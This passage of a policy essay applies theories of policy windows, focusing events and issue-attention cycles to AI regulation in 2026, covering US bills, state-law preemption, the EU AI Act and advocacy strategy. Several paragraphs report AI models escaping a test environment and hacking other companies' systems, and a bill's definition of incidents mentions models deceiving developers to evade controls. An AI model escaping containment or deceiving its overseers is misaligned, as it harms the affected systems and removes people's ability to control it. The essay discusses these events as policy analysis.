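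Dan Kahan, Donald Braman, John Gastil and Paul Slovic objected that this treats a difference of values as a mistake. In their account, people fear the risks that offend their idea of a good society. One person worries that guns will kill children and another that gun control will leave families defenceless, and better statistics won't settle their disagreement. In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of a later book by Sunstein, the four argue that leaving such questions to expert cost-benefit analysis separates the law from what citizens care about. They concede that it may also spare the country a divisive fight over whose values the law endorses.

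In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) replied that cultural differences in fear result largely from limited reasoning, because people pick up their beliefs from those around them. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered that a democracy may not simply dismiss public fears on that ground. Both claims can be true, because a belief can have a poor origin and still express something its holder would defend after careful thought. The practical question is whether people still hold the belief once they have had time and good information.

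Cambridge is one of the few places that tested whether public alarm could produce good law. Given the 5–4 vote and the overflowing hearings, the alarm might well have ended in a ban. After four months, residents with no background in biology research reached roughly the same conclusion as the NIH, which counts against leaving such decisions to experts alone. They were also still concerned about scientists controlling experiments in which they have an interest, a problem that Sullivan's letter mentions and that no estimate of risk would have removed. The seat for a community representative gave residents some collective control over this. Kuran and Sunstein could fairly reply that the residents' board worked because it was insulated from public pressure, much as they recommend for civil servants.

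The drug law only partly supports either side. The public's fear was accurate, and the companies that had called thalidomide safe were wrong. Much of the law's disputed harm comes from the requirement to prove effectiveness, which Kefauver and his expert witnesses had wanted but the frightened public had not asked for. But Breyer's and Sunstein's concern applies well to the following years, when Congress investigated visible injuries and ignored patients waiting for new drugs.

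### Which conditions went with better law

On the evidence above, Cambridge did best on the four questions, although its task was the easiest. Some of the judgements in the table are debatable.

| Question | Drug law, 1962 | Cambridge ordinance, 1977 | Superfund, 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it deal with the harm that caused the alarm? | Partly | Yes, though the harm was hypothetical | Yes, though the harm at Love Canal is unproven |
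| Are the costs in proportion? | Disputed | Probably | Probably not for many sites |
| Can it change? | Slowly | Yes, along with the federal rules | Yes, but Congress mainly added money |
| Is there a body able to learn? | Yes, under lopsided pressure | Yes | Yes, but it can't move the money to larger risks |

Kefauver had been working on his bill for years, the Environmental Protection Agency on a waste law and the NIH on its guidelines, so having a proposal ready does not explain the difference. Cambridge also had a pause with an end date, which let the council respond to the alarm at once and decide later. Harvard's biologists could tell the board what a ban would do to them, whereas nobody at the thalidomide hearings could speak for future patients who would go without drugs that companies never developed. Because the ordinance referred to federal guidelines that the NIH was bound to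 update, the council's rules could change without another crisis.

These suggestions come from only three cases, which can support almost any pattern. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, so at least 13 combinations are missing here. Cambridge also differed from the other two cases in ways unrelated to its procedure, such as being a small city with two great universities. Selection bias is another problem, as it is in studies of backlash. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that they picked examples that illustrate their theory well, and historians remember Asilomar partly because it went smoothly.

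Timing may matter as much as the procedure. If the bacteria had been dangerous, six months of study followed by permission could have been a disaster, and Vellucci's ban would now look wise. A better test would compare places that faced the same risk at the same time. Several other American towns and states considered rules on recombinant DNA in the late 1970s, some with citizens' panels and some without. Researchers could check which rules lasted, what they cost and whether laboratories moved away.

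## Policy windows and the laws that opposition to AI could bring

Estes Kefauver's drug bill was stalled in the Senate until the thalidomide disaster, though he had not written it to prevent such disasters. Political scientists' theories about why a proposal can fail for years and then pass within months help in judging whether opposition to AI will produce safety-relevant law. Safety-relevant law here means rules that lower the chance of severe harm, such as mass deaths or an AI system that nobody can stop. Examples are outside testing, mandatory incident reporting, and official power to halt dangerous training or block a release. Such rules use collective control to make the system more controllable. A ban on a local data centre may be good policy, but it doesn't count because it only gives residents control over their own exposure.

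### Streams, focusing events and fading attention

John Kingdon published the best-known theory of policy windows in 1984, after 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He adapted an older idea, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers move separately through an organisation and meet partly by accident. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) also describes this older idea.

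Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem because of statistics, complaints or a disaster. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals and discard those that look unworkable or too expensive. The politics stream consists of the public mood, elections, changes of officials and pressure from organised groups. A policy window opens when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide, and somebody usually has to bring them together before it closes.

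Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) conclude that advocates need to have a solution ready, because officials' attention often moves on before anyone can design one from scratch, and that most windows close unused. But unused windows leave little evidence. A researcher who starts from a law and works backwards will always find that a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood coincided, because otherwise there would be no law. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, similarly complains that the theory's concepts are flexible enough to fit almost any case and that most scholars apply them superficially.

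Thomas Birkland studied the disasters that can open a policy window. He called them focusing events, which are sudden, rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he found that most of them change which issues dominate a field, and that organised groups then try to widen or contain the issue.

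Disasters vary widely in their political results. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Public anger at the visible damage from the 1989 Exxon Valdez tanker spill in Alaska ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete political results, which Birkland attributes to its intangible effects and to the already polarised debate over nuclear power.

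Attention then tends to fade. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Downs (1972) described a cycle that starts with a problem only experts worry about. Some event alarms the public, which at first believes a determined effort will solve the problem. People then discover what a solution would cost and who benefits from the present arrangement. They get discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over. Downs thought this was most likely when a problem hurts a minority, comes from arrangements that benefit many others, and does not stay exciting for long. He also thought the agencies and programmes created during the alarm often outlive it.

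Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested Downs's issue-attention cycle against changes to US federal organisations. Activity in a policy area peaked during or immediately after the height of public concern, as the cycle predicts. This suggests that advocates have a few years at most to act.

### Washington in 2026

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a change in mood among officials to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI and trying to override state safety laws.

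In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into other systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but the incident came close to Birkland's definition of a focusing event because it was sudden, everyone learned of it at the same time, and it suggested worse to come. Days later, on 23 July, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The incident had intangible effects like those of Three Mile Island, but the parties had not yet taken fixed positions on AI.

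Pressure also came from inside the companies. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI developers published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it had 1,224 signatures and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Because the letter asked for the ability to slow down, people who disagree about whether to slow down could all sign it.

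In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, 2026). By early October, David Robinson had quit OpenAI, where he had led the writing of its safety reports, and called its culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, 2026). In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws described recent model behaviour as a warning shot and urged the companies to work together on pacing.

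Anthropic's chief executive made the most prominent call for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the OpenAI incident could have been catastrophic with more capable models. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that the United States then seek an agreement with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably.

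David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told AI companies they could slow down without asking anyone's permission (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said on television that he opposed a moratorium and that safety was the companies' responsibility. On 14 September, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.

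Trump then shifted his position somewhat. On 29 September he signed an accord with six AI companies covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, but Mascellino (2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) notes that it is voluntary. Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying he did not mind guardrails, so long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

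Voters gave the Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though they note that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. The president can still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

On 12 November, nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal (2026). They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the dangers. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under that law have had to show they lost money or property, and judges seldom stop an industry over harm that hasn't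 happened. The plaintiffs are more likely to obtain internal documents than a halt to development, if the case survives long enough for them to demand those documents.

In Kingdon's terms, Washington had a recognised problem and several ready proposals by the autumn, but not yet favourable politics. Hindsight could bias a later judgement of whether 2026 was a policy window, so it is fairer to set the test now. If Congress has passed none of compulsory outside testing, incident reporting or a power to stop dangerous models by the end of 2027, then any window that the events of 2026 opened went unused.

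### The proposals and the fight over state laws

Congress had dozens of AI bills before it by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The table covers the main ones that deal with severe harm.

| Proposal | What it would do | Weak point for safety |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model; require incident reports | Useful only while the developer can still switch the model off |
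| FRONTIER Act, July | Require risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports | Replaces state laws on the same subjects |
| Senate draft, September | Impose a duty of care; let the government block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |
| OpenAI's proposal | Require a government evaluation before release | The evaluator can't block the release |
| White House accord, September | Commit six companies to audits and board oversight | Voluntary |
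| Amodei's principles, November | Require testing, resident evaluators and a speed limit on AI that builds AI | An outline, opposed by the administration |

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that, under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model anyway if the government's testing centre missed a deadline. The rule's strength would therefore depend on the centre's staffing, and a company in a hurry would benefit if the centre were underfunded.

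The FRONTIER Act goes further on reporting. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of its sponsors, critical safety incidents include theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A new Commerce Department official would receive the reports and license the outside auditors. The deception clause excludes anything that happens inside a designed evaluation. This makes sense for staged tests, but developers could dispute how it applies to a test that goes wrong, like OpenAI's.

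The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The House referred it to committee on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending there.

Most of the argument has been about whether federal law should override state AI laws. In 2025 Congress twice rejected proposals that would have overridden them without putting anything in their place. The Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and a second attempt failed in December, as *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* recounts. In June 2026, Roll Call (2026) reported, the sponsors drafted a bill that offered federal duties in exchange for a three-year override of state laws that regulate the development of models, including the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock called the draft the best federal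 framework anyone had yet proposed, but thought the override made it harmful on balance.

The July version overrides less, replacing state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting but not general laws, the protection of minors or states' own purchases of AI. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that the override isn't tied to the federal duties, so if a court struck down the duties, states would have lost their laws with nothing to replace them. One extra sentence could fix this. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, accepts an override only if it is narrow and conditional, and wants the government to do the auditing until a trustworthy private market exists.

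CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) found that the toughest state bills stalled, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. Giving up these laws in exchange for federal audits might be a good trade. The bigger loss would be the states' freedom to pass stronger laws after the next incident, which also gives companies a reason to accept federal rules.

#### The charge of regulatory capture

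*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, resident evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The proposals include government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei still opposes a pause because he thinks authoritarian states would get ahead.

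Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios (2026). The phrase usually means that a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. Here the suspicion is that a leading company wants rules its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The suspicion extends beyond the right. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours regulation but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation and the companies are unfit to design it.

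In October, Sacks made a more specific complaint about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model, which he said would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He has a point, because many start-ups can afford to reach that threshold. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, 10²⁵ calculations take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, and the price falls as chips improve. The FRONTIER Act avoids some of this problem because its duties depend on the developer's size.

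The charge fits the speed limit much less well, because a compulsory wait before a stronger model can help build the next one would slow whoever is ahead the most, and Anthropic is at or near the front. Rules that suit a company can also make the public safer, as the nuclear industry's inspection institute did after Three Mile Island.

### What the European Union did in July

In July 2026 the European Union (EU) both tightened and relaxed its AI Act of 2024. According to The National Law Review (2026), the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July. It banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude pictures, from 2 December 2026. It also postponed the duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028, a delay of 16 months for software used in hiring, lending or policing.

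Both changes affect people who never chose the technology. Neither a woman whose colleague feeds her photograph into an app nor a job applicant screened by software can control their exposure to it. But the first case has an obvious victim and culprit, and few companies will defend the product in public. Around the New Year, Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, had produced sexualised images of real women and children at users' request. The US Senate reacted just as quickly, passing a bill on 13 January to let victims of such images sue. In August, a tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026) still listed the bill as having passed only the Senate.

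The politics of the high-risk duties were the opposite, because thousands of employers and software companies knew exactly what compliance would cost them, while most applicants the rules would protect don't know when software has rejected them.

The delay did not affect the part of the AI Act that matters most for severe harm. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December over AI agents that got out of test environments. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers that kind of testing. The EU agreed these powers before the opposition of 2026, so they are not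 evidence that a backlash produces safety law, but they may show the value of having a law in place when an incident happens.

### Whether a backlash helps such laws to pass

The hope that a backlash will bring lasting laws that make AI safer depends on three claims: officials respond to public opinion when voters care about an issue, what the public wants from AI law overlaps with what would make AI safer, and rules passed in a moment of alarm tend to stay. If each claim had a 60% chance of being true in this case, independently of the others, the chance of all three would be 22%. The chance that a backlash would make the difference is lower still, because employees, executives and legislators are pressing for similar laws and might get one without it.

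#### Do officials respond?

Paul Burstein's 2003 review, *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy*, concluded that opinion has a substantial effect on policy, and a larger one on issues the public cares about. But in a 2014 study of 1,779 proposed policies, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect once they accounted for the preferences of the rich and of organised interests. Rich and average citizens agree about most policies, so it is hard to separate their influence, but the finding suggests that public opposition to AI may not become law if wealthy AI companies resist it.

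The events of September support both views. Saunders noticed that while Johnson was telling the companies to look after safety themselves, he had scheduled a House vote that week on who should pay for the electricity infrastructure that data centres need. Members had already written an antitrust bill that the AI companies had asked for, but it was not getting a vote. Congress was responding to opposition to AI, but to the part concerned with electricity bills.

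Industry can also spend money to defeat legislators who regulate AI. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors, planned to spend many millions on advertisements against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote his state's AI safety law, when he ran for Congress. Such spending can discourage other legislators even if the target wins. But candidates can recover from it. The cryptocurrency industry spent about $40 million to help defeat Sherrod Brown in Ohio in 2024, and two years later Brown won the state's other Senate seat after a campaign in which he criticised data centres.

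#### Does the public want the same rules?

The AP-NORC and Quinnipiac polls found large majorities in favour of independent safety standards and of government keeping AI under human control, so public opinion appears to overlap heavily with AI safety policy. But supporting safety standards in a poll takes little effort, and people have acted on other issues. They have collected signatures and voted against data centres, and the worries they mention most are jobs, electricity bills and other people's misuse of AI. A member of Congress could address all these concerns with cheaper electricity, retraining grants and a ban on fake nude images, without doing anything about the most dangerous models.

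In Kingdon's theory, solutions exist before the problem arrives, and advocates attach them to whatever people are angry about. Kefauver's requirement that companies prove their drugs work became law in this way. Legislators who need to be seen acting on AI may choose the FRONTIER Act simply because it is already written. This is plausible, and it makes preparing bills more important than exactly what the public is angry about. Anyone else with a bill ready can use the same opportunity, including companies that mainly want to get rid of state laws.

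#### Do the rules last?

Downs thought that institutions outlast the alarm that created them, and the Food and Drug Administration's power to demand trials has lasted more than sixty years. But Eric Patashnik found in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) that reforms survive when they create groups with a stake in keeping them, and that others gradually weaken once the public stops watching. Under the FRONTIER Act, the licensed auditors would have such a stake. No group would have a similar stake in the duty to report incidents, since the people it protects won't know who they are. The EU delayed its high-risk rules by more than a year before most of them had applied to anyone.

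Public attention to AI may not fade as it usually does with other issues. Downs's cycle fits problems that most people rarely encounter, whereas half of American adults now use chatbots, and new incidents keep occurring. But although many people use AI, its severe risks have so far hurt almost nobody. The costs of slowing down may also soon become visible. Klaassen and colleagues report a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares in the days after the midterms, which they link to the change in Congress. Voters with retirement savings in those shares may take more interest in what caution costs, as Downs would expect.

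Partisanship is the other danger to lasting rules. Opposition to AI is still more bipartisan than most issues, but confidence in the government's handling of AI splits by party. In 2024, under Joe Biden, Democrats were more confident than Republicans that the government would regulate AI well. By 2026, under Trump, Republicans were the more confident party. Pew found the new pattern as early as spring 2025, when 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively.

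People seem to be judging whoever is in charge, a form of collective control that changes hands with each election. A safety law passed by a Democratic Congress and enforced by the Trump administration could disappoint both sides, because Democrats would distrust the enforcer and Republicans would distrust the authors. If the law gives officials wide discretion, each new administration can enforce it differently. Less discretionary rules, such as a fixed list of incidents that companies must report, would probably survive a change of party better than a general power to block unsafe models, though that power could do more good in an emergency.

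### Whether safety advocates should join wider movements

Safety advocates disagree about how to respond to this anger. Some want to ally with artists, unions, environmentalists and residents who oppose AI for their own reasons. Remmelt Ellen's *We are not alone* (2023) argues that many communities already want to stop large technology companies from scaling up unsafe AI, and that people worried about extinction should work with them. Holly Elmore, who went on to lead the campaign group PauseAI US, argued in *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public* (2023) that advocates had relied too much on quiet influence inside companies and government, and that outside pressure would help the insiders too.

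Anton Leicht, an AI policy analyst, took the other side in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025). He fears that advocates could not steer a popular movement they had started. Members who joined over jobs or dislike of technology companies would outnumber those concerned with catastrophe, and the movement's demands would shift toward their concerns. Opponents would also portray the movement as an artificial creation of wealthy donors, which would damage advocates' credibility with officials. The November ballot measures support part of this argument, since the largest mobilisation against AI infrastructure so far produced bans on buildings but no safety testing requirements.

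Leicht's objection is strongest for advocates who want carefully designed rules, because a coalition united only by dislike of AI won't defend an auditor licensing scheme. It is weaker for those who want to stop AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown, because making the risk very small would take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

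People who agree with Lifland want roughly what the angriest opponents of AI want, at least for the first few years, and risk less by making a blunt demand. Those who agree with Amodei need legislators who will read a long bill, and a movement calling for an end to AI may make Republicans less willing to sponsor it. The dispute about allies is therefore largely about how much time safety requires, which campaigning experience can't settle.

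An advocate who thinks a data centre's water use is trivial, but campaigns on it because neighbours care, is asking people to act on a reason he doesn't believe. If they find out, they will have good reason to doubt his warnings about extinction too. Groups can avoid this problem by forming alliances around demands they share. A union that wants to know which employers use screening software and a safety group that wants to know about escaped models can both support compulsory disclosure, each for its own reasons. The November lawsuit is an early attempt at something similar, with consumer groups using an ordinary business law to press a case about catastrophe.
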